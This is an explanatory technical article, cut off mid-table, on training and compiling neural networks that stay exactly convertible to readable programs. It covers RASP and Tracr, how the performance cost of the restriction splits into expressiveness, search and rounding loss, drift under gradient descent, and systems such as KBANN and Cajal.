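# The performance cost of keeping trained neural networks convertible to programs

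## What it means for a network to stay convertible to a program

A neural network is a function built from a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually nobody can state the rule the finished network follows, even though it works. A small line of research designs networks so that their trained weights can be translated exactly and automatically into source code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained such networks and converted them into Python programs that compute the same outputs.

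An ordinary network is hard to audit or debug, whereas programmers can set breakpoints in a Python program, run code-analysis tools on it and, in principle, prove that it never produces some forbidden output. The better-known alternative is to train an ordinary network and then analyze how it works, but at least one large team doing this has narrowed its goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it has shifted substantially toward work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. Making a network readable from the start avoids the need for this later analysis, but it restricts the network and lowers its performance.

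### Weights, gradient descent and the parts of a transformer

Training needs a score to improve. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers, averaged over the examples, and lower is better. Gradient descent reduces it in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the step as

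w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∂C/∂w

where w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, C is the average loss on the training examples, and η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The method relies on small changes in the weights making small changes in the loss. Programs lack this property, since nobody can turn an "equals" into a "less than" by one thousandth, and much of the trouble with training programs comes from that mismatch.

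Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. It represents each token and its position as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as a kind of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

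Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head in such a layer computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. It scores each query against the keys, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds the average of the values, weighted by those shares, to the stream. Ordinary attention spreads the shares over many positions, while hard attention gives the whole share to one position, which is much closer to how a program looks up a variable. Feed-forward layers, the other kind, transform the vector at each position separately, so anything they use from elsewhere in the sequence must have arrived through attention.

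### Program classes, compiling and decompiling

A program class is a set of programs in a fixed language, together with the network weights that correspond to them exactly. Compiling turns a program into network weights that compute the same function, and decompiling does the reverse. A network is convertible if its weights lie inside a program class, so that decompiling is exact and automatic. Drift is the movement of the weights out of the class during training.

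Many of the classes studied so far build on RASP, a small language whose operations *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) matched to the parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles RASP programs, but somebody has to write the program first. Weiss and colleagues do not expect any researcher to write a strong language model in RASP, and for tasks like that the only hope is to let training find the program.

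Friedman and colleagues define their class of convertible networks by restricting the weights. Each variable, such as the token or the position, gets its own block of the residual stream. An attention head must use exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It matches queries to keys with a table that pairs each value of the query variable with a single value of the key variable. For example, a head that copies the previous token uses position as both query and key, and token as the value. Its table pairs position 5 with position 4, position 4 with position 3, and so on. A converter only has to read the chosen variables and the table from the weights.

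With two variables of ten possible values each, such a head has 2 × 2 × 2 ways to pick its variables and 10¹⁰ possible tables, or 80 billion settings. These settings are isolated points among all possible weights, so gradient descent cannot move from one to another. Training therefore uses a continuous relaxation of the discrete choices, in which the head holds a mixture of the options and gradient descent gradually shifts the proportions. If training goes well, one option ends up with nearly all of the weight.

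### Inside the class, near it, or alike in behaviour

Saying that a network "implements a program" can mean three different things. In the strongest sense, which is the only one that makes the network convertible, the weights lie exactly in the class. The program then agrees with the network on every input, including untested ones, and follows the same steps.

A weaker claim is that the weights lie near the convertible class. For example, an attention head that sends 97% of its attention to the previous token and scatters the rest almost copies that token. Rounding the 97% up to 100% changes the head only slightly, but in a large network such changes can add up. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that closeness gives no general guarantee for networks whose units are Boolean gates such as AND and OR. There are ever larger networks, each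 trained as well as its relaxation allows, in which every unit comes arbitrarily close to settling on one gate, yet the rounded network stays worse than the best discrete network by a fixed amount.

Weights can also match the class only after a change of coordinates. Every layer reads and writes the residual stream through a matrix, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust all the matrices to compensate, and get the same function with completely different weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained transformer with a slightly simplified normalisation step, with a tiny effect on its loss. A rotated copy of a convertible network still runs the same program, but a converter built to find "position" in its own block would find a blend of every variable there, and would fail until somebody worked out the rotation and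 undid it.

Even ordinary transformers match a program exactly if the programming language is permissive enough. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a GPT-2-style transformer has an equivalent program in their dialect, D-RASP, provided that its normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones. The residual stream at each layer is a linear function of the program's variables. But a line of D-RASP code can contain an arbitrary table of real numbers or an arbitrary function, so the program can include much of the original network. Keeping a network within a class that includes nearly every network therefore reduces accuracy little, but does little to guarantee that its program is readable.

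The weakest claim is that a network behaves like a program, which does not establish that it computes its answers the same way. In *Tracr*, Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program into a transformer, then trained a projection to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled program used a separate slot for every possible position. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that, for transformers that process nested brackets, optimal solutions can also have many different attention patterns.

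Faithfulness is how closely an extracted program matches both what the network computes and how it computes it. Tests of faithfulness vary in strictness. Huang and colleagues use match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. They accept a program if its match accuracy reaches 90%.

A discrete network does not guarantee an exact program either. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid ordinary transformers because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. They train a network whose choices gradually become discrete, then recover code by testing hypotheses about the attention heads and fitting formulas to the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward parts. The code is only a close approximation of the network,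 and Zhang and colleagues distinguish this "abstract program recovery" from the "faithful forward decompilation" of Friedman and colleagues.

### Counting the loss

A convertible network that scores worse than an ordinary one may do so because its language is too poor, because training missed the good programs, or because rounding spoiled a good relaxed network. The remedies differ, so it pays to keep the amounts apart:

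total loss = expressiveness loss + search loss + rounding loss

Expressiveness loss is the performance lost because even the best program in the class is worse than the best unrestricted network. Search loss is the performance lost because training does not find that best program. Rounding loss is the performance lost when the nearest discrete program replaces the relaxed network. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

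| Network | Loss (invented) | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted network | 0.30 | |
| Best program in the class | 0.36 | expressiveness loss, 0.06 |
| Relaxed network when training ends | 0.41 | search loss, 0.05 |
| Program after rounding | 0.47 | rounding loss, 0.06 |

The total is 0.17. A richer language could recover at most 0.06 of it, and the other 0.11 would remain unless training or rounding improved.

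This scheme derives from Bottou and Bousquet's, which splits a learner's excess error into approximation error (the family of functions is too small), estimation error (there are too few examples) and optimisation error (the minimisation stops early). Approximation error corresponds to expressiveness loss. Estimation and optimisation error both fall under search loss if one measures on fresh data. Rounding has no counterpart because their learner never changes form after training.

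Expressiveness loss cannot be negative if the unrestricted network could also have the weights of any program in the class. A relaxed network is not yet limited to that class, so search loss can be negative. For example, suppose a unit must eventually choose one Boolean gate, and the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Any single gate outputs 0 or 1 for that input, so its average squared error is 0.5. An even mixture of AND and OR outputs 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.25. The mixture has a lower error than any program available to the unit, but this advantage disappears when the unit has to pick a gate.

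Gerlach makes this exact by splitting the search loss into two parts. The training gap is the trained relaxed network's loss minus that of the best relaxed network, and it is never negative. The relaxation gap is the best relaxed network's loss minus that of the best discrete network, and it is never positive, because the relaxed class contains every discrete network. In the invented example, if the best relaxed network has a loss of 0.33, the training gap is 0.08 and the relaxation gap is −0.03, which add up to the search loss of 0.05. If better training brings the relaxed network's loss down to 0.34, the search loss falls to −0.02. But if rounding still produces the same program, with a loss of 0.47, the rounding loss rises to 0.13 and the final program is no better. The sum of the search and rounding losses can never fall below zero, since no rounded program beats the best program.

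Rounding loss is the easiest term to observe, because an experimenter can run the same network before and after rounding. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call it the discretization gap and put it at about 3% of accuracy for standard logic gate networks. The other two terms are harder to separate, because nobody can try every program in a class of realistic size. Writing one of those programs by hand helps, because the best program in the class must be at least as good. Friedman and colleagues blame optimisation for most of their failures, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program that training did not find.

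The best unrestricted network can't be found either, so experiments use an ordinary trained network in its place, which has its own search loss. If that network ended at 0.34 in the invented example, the published gap would be 0.13 instead of 0.17. The gap can also change sign. On a task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, Friedman and colleagues' convertible network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where higher is better) of 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. The restriction may still lower the best achievable score. The convertible network may have done better here because the training set was small, at about 14,000 sentences, and a smaller family of functions tends to have a lower estimation error, or because the standard network's training missed a better solution.

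### Costs that accuracy does not show

A convertible network can match an ordinary one in accuracy and still be larger. Reserving a separate part of the residual stream for every variable keeps the variables readable but takes up space. Lindner and colleagues compiled a network that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and they could compress its stream from 14 numbers wide to 6 without hurting performance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers also often have more layers than they need, because the compiler assigns operations to layers by rule of thumb. Training a network instead of compiling it does not necessarily make it smaller. Weiss and colleagues' hand-written RASP program for sorting needs two layers and one attention head, while the best sorting network that Friedman and colleagues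 trained used three layers and eight heads. Logic gate networks are an exception because, after rounding, they replace ordinary arithmetic with Boolean operations that take little compute, which is the main reason people build them.

The program can also be tedious to follow, even when the conversion is exact. One network that Friedman and colleagues trained to sort sequences of at most eight tokens converts into about 300 lines of Python, not counting the weights of its final classifier. Much of the code consists of piecemeal heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 or a 4 and nudges the output at certain positions accordingly.

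In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string, and its full D-RASP translation was 16,201,616 lines long. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The exactness theorem covers the full translation, which is too long to read, while the evidence for the three-line version is its match accuracy on sampled inputs.

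## How a program is compiled into transformer weights

Compiling is easier than decompiling because a working program already exists and only the weights must be found. It also shows why convertible networks tend to be large. The natural starting point is RASP, a small programming language by Weiss and colleagues.

### Writing a program in RASP

A RASP program works on sequences the same length as the input. It starts with `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise functions change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, `indices + 1` adds one to the value at every position.

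Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test such as "equals", and returns a table of true and false values with a row for each query and a column for each key. `aggregate` takes that table and a sequence of values, and at each position averages the values whose columns are true in that position's row. For example, if the first row is true only in the first column, the second row in the first two, and the third row in all three, the values 10, 20 and 30 become 10, 15 and 20. The table corresponds to an attention pattern, and an attention head does the averaging.

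RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts the true entries in each row of a table. If the table marks which letters in "hello" are the same, `selector_width` returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs.

The program that reverses a string takes five lines:

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
length     = 1 / aggregate(everywhere, indicator(indices == 0))
opposite   = length - indices - 1
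flip       = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse    = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line marks every pair of positions. The indicator is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the whole string is one divided by the length, and the second line inverts that average to get the length. On the input "hey", `opposite` is 2, 1, 0, so the first position reads from the last, the middle one from itself and the last from the first, which gives "yeh".

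RASP leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another depends only on those two positions, because an attention score does too. Weiss and colleagues' compiler determines how many layers and heads a program needs, but it doesn't produce weights. The reversal program needs two layers of one head each, because `flip` must be computed after `length`.

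### Filling in the weights

Tracr produces them. A tiny program is enough to follow how. For inputs of up to three letters from the alphabet a, b, c, this one copies the previous letter to each position and checks whether the current letter repeats it:

```
before   = select(indices, indices, key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, tokens)
repeat   = (tokens == previous)
```

Lindner and colleagues' compiler first turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation, then lists the values that each node can take. The lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length beforehand. Here `tokens`, `previous` and `indices` each have three possible values, and `repeat` has two.

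Each possible value of a variable gets its own slot in the residual stream. The slot holds 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. Each variable occupies its own orthogonal subspace, so writing to one variable never changes another. If the programmer declares a variable numerical, it takes a single slot that holds the number. One further slot always holds the constant 1. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing to select must still read from somewhere. A start marker therefore precedes every input. The tiny program needs 13 slots: four for the token (three letters and the marker), three for the position, one for the constant, three for `previous` and two for `repeat`.

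The compiler then translates each operation separately. For a `select` it writes the test directly into the matrix that scores queries against keys, with a 1 where the test holds and a 0 where it fails. It gives the start marker a score of one half, so that the marker beats every failed match and loses to every successful one. Finally it multiplies all the scores by 100. For the input "cab" the scores before that multiplication are:

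```
                marker   c     a     b
reading at c     0.5     0     0     0
reading at a     0.5     1     0     0
reading at b     0.5     0     1     0
```

A head's shares are proportional to the exponentials of its scores. At the letter b the scores are 50, 0, 100 and 0, so the marker's share is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², and practically everything goes to the letter a. This is ordinary attention, pushed so far that it acts as hard attention. The head then multiplies the shares by the values, which are the letter slots of each token:

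```
   shares            values           previous
 mk  c  a  b         a  b  c          a  b  c
                mk   0  0  0
c 1  0  0  0     c   0  0  1     c    0  0  0
a 0  1  0  0  ×  a   1  0  0  =  a    0  0  1
b 0  0  1  0     b   0  1  0     b    1  0  0
```

The result is blank at the first position, c at the second and a at the third. The full 13-by-13 matrix that computes this head's scores has only three nonzero entries: 100 for "position 1 reads position 0", 100 for "position 2 reads position 1", and 50 for the marker. Anyone who knows what each slot represents can recover the program line from these entries.

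Elementwise functions become lookup tables in a feed-forward layer. To compute `repeat`, the layer has one hidden unit for each of the nine pairs of letters. The unit for the pair (a, b) can compute max(0, t + p − 1), where t is the slot for "token is a" and p is the slot for "previous is b". The result is 1 when both slots are 1, and 0 otherwise. The layer's second matrix then connects each unit to the right answer, true for the three matching pairs and false for the other six. For numerical functions, the layer instead approximates the output by using its hidden units to sort the input into buckets, placed around the values that can occur. Each bucket has its own output.

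The counting operation computes w, the number of positions that a selector marks. An attention head attends equally to those positions and the start marker, so the marker receives a share of 1/(1 + w). The next feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal of this share and subtracts one. If the selector marks all three letters of "hey", the share is 1/4 and the count is 3.

The last step is to assign the operations to layers and assemble the matrices. Each operation must come after everything it depends on, and attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. The tiny program leaves no layer unused, because `previous` goes in the first attention layer and `repeat` in the feed-forward layer after it. Lindner and colleagues' program for the fraction of x's so far has to mark the x's in a feed-forward layer before it can average them in an attention layer. Their networks start with an attention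 layer, so the compiled version has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

Some RASP programs need rewriting before they can be compiled. RASP lets a selector join two tests with "and" or "or". For "and", one can add the two score matrices, so that pairs passing both tests score 2, and give the marker 1.5. The same sum fails for "or", because pairs that pass both tests score 2 and pairs that pass only one score 1. After the multiplication by 100, the pairs scoring 2 take all the attention, although all these pairs should get equal shares. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the variables sit in separate subspaces, no other score matrix fixes this, except for very restricted tests. They still compiled programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described, after modifying a few. RASP also cannot express probabilities, whereas parts of real language models often work by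 making some next tokens more likely and others less.

### What compiled weights cost in size

The stream's width is the total number of values its variables can take, plus the fixed slots. For the three-line program with V letters and n positions, the width is 2V + n + 4. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 positions, it would be 101,004. Storing each variable as a single number would remove most of this width, but Tracr's heads can only match queries and keys that have a slot for every value.

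Lookup tables grow even faster, and the one for `repeat` needs V² hidden units, which is 9 for three letters and 2.5 billion for 50,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are unnecessary, because V units, one for each matching pair, would detect every repeat. A general-purpose compiler doesn't find this shortcut because it works from the function's table of results. The standard way around the ban on "or" uses extra slots for a similar reason, since it merges two variables into one that has a value for every combination. Two variables of ten values each take 20 slots separately and 100 when merged. Tracr also reserves slots for a variable in layers that don't use it, though the compression described earlier can reduce this waste.

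The programs have fewer unnecessary layers than one might expect. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers at the size each RASP program requires, then with one layer removed. To check that the drop in accuracy came from the missing layer and not the missing heads, they also trained versions with one layer fewer but twice the heads and twice the width. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

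| Task | Layers and heads in the program | Trained at that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally frequent | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Check one type of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

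Sorting was the only task on which performance did not drop. The RASP program sorts inputs from any alphabet, but the networks were trained only on a small one. They appear to have counted how often each token occurs, which takes one attention head, and computed the sorted sequence from the counts.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained one-layer networks that reversed strings of a's and b's almost perfectly, although reversal appears to need two layers. Those networks write their output one token at a time, while a RASP program produces all positions at once, so the layer counts are not strictly comparable. The networks also failed on strings shorter or longer than those in training, whereas a compiled reversal works at every length up to its maximum. Some of the extra size of a compiled network provides this generality, which a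 test on strings of the training lengths does not measure.

Training a transformer of the right size does not usually produce the compiled program either. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, the trained network's attention patterns clearly matched the program's on only one of eight tasks, which was counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker. The reversal network matched in part: its second head did what `flip` does, but its first attended mostly to the last position instead of averaging over the whole string. When Weiss and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the program's attention patterns, networks for three of the harder tasks reached over 99% accuracy with patterns close to the compiled ones. An ordinary transformer can therefore implement these programs, though training may not find them unless the program's attention patterns are supplied.

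### Compiling one part and training the rest

A programmer often knows one step of a task, such as "if the image shows a 1, return it unchanged", but not how to write the part that recognises a 1. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language, Cajal, for this situation. Cajal programs handle only true, false and functions of them, and each program compiles to a matrix.

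Multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so it maps a weighted sum of two inputs to the same weighted sum of their outputs. This restricts how one can represent true and false. Suppose true is the number 2 and false is the number 5. A linear map on single numbers multiplies by some fixed w, so a function that always returns true would need both 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which is impossible. If true is instead the vector (1, 0) and false is (0, 1), one can choose the output for each independently, because they are basis vectors, and write the two outputs as the columns of a matrix. The function that always returns true has (1, 0) in both columns.

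Cajal computes a conditional as a weighted sum of its branches so that gradient descent can work through it. If the condition is the vector (α₁, α₂), the output is α₁ times the first branch plus α₂ times the second. For an exact true or false, this gives the same answer as an ordinary conditional. Most languages for building networks pick one branch instead, so small changes in the condition don't affect the output, and gradient descent can't tell how to adjust the condition.

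The language also has linear types, which require a program to use each variable exactly once. Without them, two programs that agree on true and false could disagree on mixtures of the two. For example, "if x then false else false" and "if x then false else x" both return false whether x is true or false. But when x is (0.5, 0.5), the first returns (0, 1) and the second returns (0.25, 0.75). The second program, which linear types exclude, gives a different result because it uses x twice and so multiplies x by itself, which no matrix can do.

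Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that if a program returns a boolean, its compiled matrix gives the vector for true when the program evaluates to true, and the vector for false when it evaluates to false. This also holds for programs with inputs, as long as the inputs are exact vectors for true and false. The theorem does not cover other inputs, such as the (1.3, 4.7) that a trained network might supply. A matrix also does not determine the text of its program, since "x" and "if x then true else false" compile to the same one. Size is also a problem, because a boolean takes 2 numbers, a function between booleans takes 4, a function that turns one such function into another takes 16, and the next level up takes 256.

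No theorem predicts how the combined network will train, so Velez-Ginorio and colleagues ran experiments with images of handwritten digits. In the first, a network had to return an image of a 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The ordinary network had one hidden layer of 400 units. The compiled network had a fixed path that copied the image, a small network of 100 hidden units to detect whether it showed a 1, and another of 300 to draw a 1. Cajal's conditional joined these parts. Both the ordinary and compiled networks had 627,200 trainable weights and learned from 60,000 pairs of images.

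Networks that behave differently can reach similar losses, so the experimenters also measured how well the output reproduced the input when the input was a 1. On their scale, 30 to 40 means a near-perfect copy, and a network that draws the same 1 every time scores about 20. The ordinary network quickly began drawing the same 1 every time and kept doing so. The compiled network copied every image for the first 100 steps, had stopped copying by step 150, and then slowly learned to copy only the 1s. The compiled network did better across four learning rates and four batch sizes, both after the same number of training steps and after ten passes through the data.

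This comparison favours the compiled network, which was given a perfect copying path. That path has 614,656 fixed weights, nearly as many as the network learned, while the ordinary network had to pass 784 pixels through 400 units. The second experiment is fairer. The task was to decide whether two digits were both even or both odd, and the compiled network joined two trainable recognisers with a compiled test for equality. It again learned faster and from less data than an ordinary network. A third design kept the two recognisers but replaced the compiled test with a small trainable matrix that started at random. It differs from the compiled network in only eight numbers, and it did slightly worse than that network but better than the ordinary one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing the task into two recognisers, with a smaller share from supplying the right eight numbers.

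The compiled parts stay fixed during training, so they remain readable. The recognisers around them are ordinary networks and may not compute what their names in the program suggest. In the first experiment, the recogniser meant to detect a 1 misjudged a badly written 1 that looked like a 2. The experimenters could locate the fault from the program's structure, force that recogniser's output to "yes", confirm that the correct image came out, and fix the error by adding a penalty for the recogniser's misjudgments.

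### Code that edits a trained network

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write code that changes an already trained network. The code p takes the existing weights W and information I about the new task, such as a rule or a few examples, and computes new weights W′ = p(W, I) without gradient descent. The language model can test up to eight versions of the code, and the best one that leaves the network's old abilities almost intact is selected.

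Some edits are small enough to follow completely. On SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions, one network had been trained on "jump" only as a one-word command and failed every longer command that contained it. The code moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output row for the jumping action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0% to 99.8%. Other edits resemble Tracr's lookup tables. To make an image classifier resist noise, the code found pairs of hidden units that had almost no effect and rewrote them as gates that detect and subtract the shift noise causes in the network's internal vectors.

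The code shows which weights the edit changes, how it selects them and what it measures first, but it does not make the network convertible to a program. The code for "jump" does not describe how the network handles "jump twice". It relies on the middle layers to process "jump" as they process "walk", and those layers are still as hard to interpret as they were before the edit.

Even the account of the edit is partly a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues describe eleven programs but tested only four of them by intervening on the edited network. In the best case, a game-playing network learned to pick up objects, and a short written rule based on the edit predicted success or failure in all 2,000 test games. The worst surprises were side effects. An edit that helped the image classifier with low-contrast pictures also lowered its accuracy on 12 of 25 sets of corrupted images, while ordinary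 fine-tuning lowered it on 2. Li and colleagues found this only through a separate round of tests.

A newly added component does not always work with the existing ones. In one test, the code installed a new symbol-substitution operation as a lookup table in 16 little-used units. The operation worked perfectly alone on inputs of familiar length, but the network got 5.95% of answers right when it had to combine the operation with an old one. Fine-tuning on examples generated from the same rule reached 100%.

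These edits also lack the protection of Tracr's wide stream, which reserves separate space for each variable. Li and colleagues applied the noise edit and then a contrast edit written for the original network. The contrast edit reused two units that now held a noise gate, because they appeared inactive on clean images. The network then misclassified 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images that it had previously classified correctly.

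## What gradient descent does to compiled weights

A compiled network starts inside its program class, but ordinary gradient descent does nothing to keep it there. Almost every direction a step could take leads out of the class. Drift therefore depends mainly on whether weights just outside the class fit the training data better than the program does, and they usually do unless the program is already perfect.

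### One step out of the class

Suppose a module computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The program class lets it read exactly one input, so its weights must be (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the correct output is x₁ + 0.2x₂, the program that reads x₁ misses only the 0.2x₂ term, so its average squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. The program that reads x₂ has an average squared error of 1² + 0.8² = 1.64, so (1, 0) is the better program.

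Training starts from there and minimises half the squared error, which for these inputs is

L = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 0.2)²

At (1, 0) the slope is 0 along w₁ and −0.2 along w₂. One gradient step at a rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.02), which is outside the class, and reduces the squared error from 0.04 to 0.18², or 0.0324. Each later step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and training converges to (1, 0.2), where the error is zero. The nearest program is still (1, 0), so rounding returns the weights to their starting point and the error to 0.04. In the accounting used earlier, the expressiveness loss is 0.04, the search loss is −0.04 and the rounding loss is 0.04.

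If the right answer were exactly x₁, the program would make no errors, every gradient would be zero, and the weights would stay at (1, 0). Noisy labels move the weights because x₂ correlates slightly with the noise in any finite sample, so the best-fitting w₂ is not quite zero. With 100 examples and noise of variance 1, it is typically about 0.1 away from zero, even though x₂ doesn't help predict the right answer.

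A penalty on w₂ can keep it at or near 0. Adding ½λw₂² to the loss moves the resting point from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + λ), closer to the class but never inside it. Adding λ|w₂| works better because once λ reaches 0.2, the penalty cancels the slope and the weight stays at exactly 0. The network then remains convertible and keeps its error of 0.04.

Compiled weights can also stay put because their gradients have vanished. An attention share p responds to its own score at the rate p(1 − p). In the three-letter program compiled with Tracr above, the start marker's share was about 2 × 10⁻²² wherever a match existed, so gradient descent would hardly change its score even if changing it would help a great deal. This freezes only heads that pick a single position. A head that averages over four matching positions has shares of 1/4, which respond at a rate of 3/16, so its scores can change. The value and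 feed-forward weights can also change.

### Superposition

Gradient descent can also move weights out of the convertible class when the network has more features to store than dimensions. Suppose a network must store three features, each either 0 or 1, in a stream two numbers wide. A program that gives each feature its own slot can store only two. Superposition stores all three by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is on, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so all three are correct. If two are on, each of their readings is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are on, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

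Overlapping features therefore interfere only when they occur together. If each is on 10% of the time, independently, the expected squared error is about 0.017. Dropping one feature and always reading it as 0 gives an error of 0.1, six times as much. If each is on half the time, overlapping is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for dropping one. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by overlapping features that are rarely active, as most features in language are. But overlapping them takes the network out of the program class.

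Lindner and colleagues forced this choice on a compiled network in the compression experiment mentioned earlier. They put one trainable matrix between the wide compiled stream and a narrower one, used it at every layer for both reading and writing, and froze all the other weights. The training loss gave equal weight to wrong outputs and to differences between the layer outputs of the compressed and original networks.

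When the program that computes the fraction of x's so far was compressed from 14 dimensions to 8, the slots for "this token is x" and for the running fraction mostly kept their own dimensions. The network dropped the slots for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need. The position slots overlapped, as expected, because a token is never in two positions at once. The input slot for the letter x and the variable computed from it also shared space, since they carry almost the same information.

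This makes the compressed sorting network described earlier more worrying. It switched to a different encoding even though the loss penalised such mismatches and training could change only one matrix. But the experiment deliberately compressed the residual stream, so it shows what gradient descent does when width is scarce and is weak evidence about a compiled network trained at full width.

Ordinary training seems to leave no spare directions for a program to occupy. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled arithmetic circuits into finished language models without any gradient steps. Every direction in the existing stream carries some variation, so clearing room there always destroys some information. Sah therefore widened the stream, adding 2,555 numbers to the original 2,560 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The enlarged model got all 1,200 six-digit arithmetic problems right, while the same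 model fine-tuned on 12,800 examples got 61.7% right. Compiled parts can evidently coexist with trained ones if they have their own space and nobody trains them further.

### KBANN: rules in, rules out

The oldest system to make the full round trip was KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built in the early 1990s. It compiled if-then rules into a network, trained the network and extracted rules from it. Each rule became a unit that gave every condition a weight of 4 and switched on only when all the conditions held. A rule with three conditions had a threshold of 10, since three true conditions add up to 12 and two only to 8. KBANN also added links with weights near zero from inputs that the rules didn't mention, so that training could bring in new conditions.

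One test was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The data held 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The starting rules came from the biological literature and, applied strictly, matched none of the promoters. Towell and Shavlik trained on all the sequences but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. The network that started from the rules made 4 errors, while an ordinary network that started from random weights made 8.

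Training had changed the initial weights of 4 into many different numbers, however. Describing when such a unit switches on requires finding every combination of inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold, and a unit with 20 links has about a million combinations. To simplify this search, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik grouped each unit's similar weights and replaced every weight with its group's average. They then deleted groups that could not affect the outcome and retrained only the thresholds. When several conditions share a weight, only the number of true ones matters. For example, weights of 3.9, 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8 average 3.975, so with a threshold of 10, the unit switches on when at least three of the four conditions hold.

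The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the trained network, partly because they came from a larger class of rules. A compiled rule required either all of its conditions or any one of them, while an extracted rule could require any number of conditions from a group. Towell and Shavlik had, in effect, chosen a class closer to what training produced. They also relied on each unit roughly keeping its original meaning during training, because the extracted rules reuse the old names. If a unit's role had changed, its rule would be correct but have a misleading name.

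### Programs blurred so that they could learn

Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, could not train exact compiled weights because the gradients vanished. Their network imitates a simple computer with a memory tape and a few registers, each holding a number. At every step, a controller chooses an instruction, two registers to read from and one to write to. The compiler writes each line of assembly code into one row of the controller's weight matrices. For training, each choice becomes a set of probabilities, and the machine carries out a blend of all the options.

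Exact compiled weights put nearly all the probability on the right choice, and training could not move them. The researchers therefore shifted some of the probability to other choices first. In one example, the correct instruction began with a probability of 0.93 and the correct registers with 0.96. This put the weights outside the class before training began, although anyone could still read the program by taking the most likely option on each line.

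The aim was to speed up a general program for inputs that share some regularity. An array lookup might always use the same index, or a list to be sorted might be out of order only near its start. The loss penalised wrong answers and extra steps. Bunel and colleagues ran each task from 100 random seeds and counted a run as a success if the resulting program was correct on every test case and faster than the original.

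| Task | Steps, original program | Steps, best learned program | Steps, best program known for these inputs | Successful runs |
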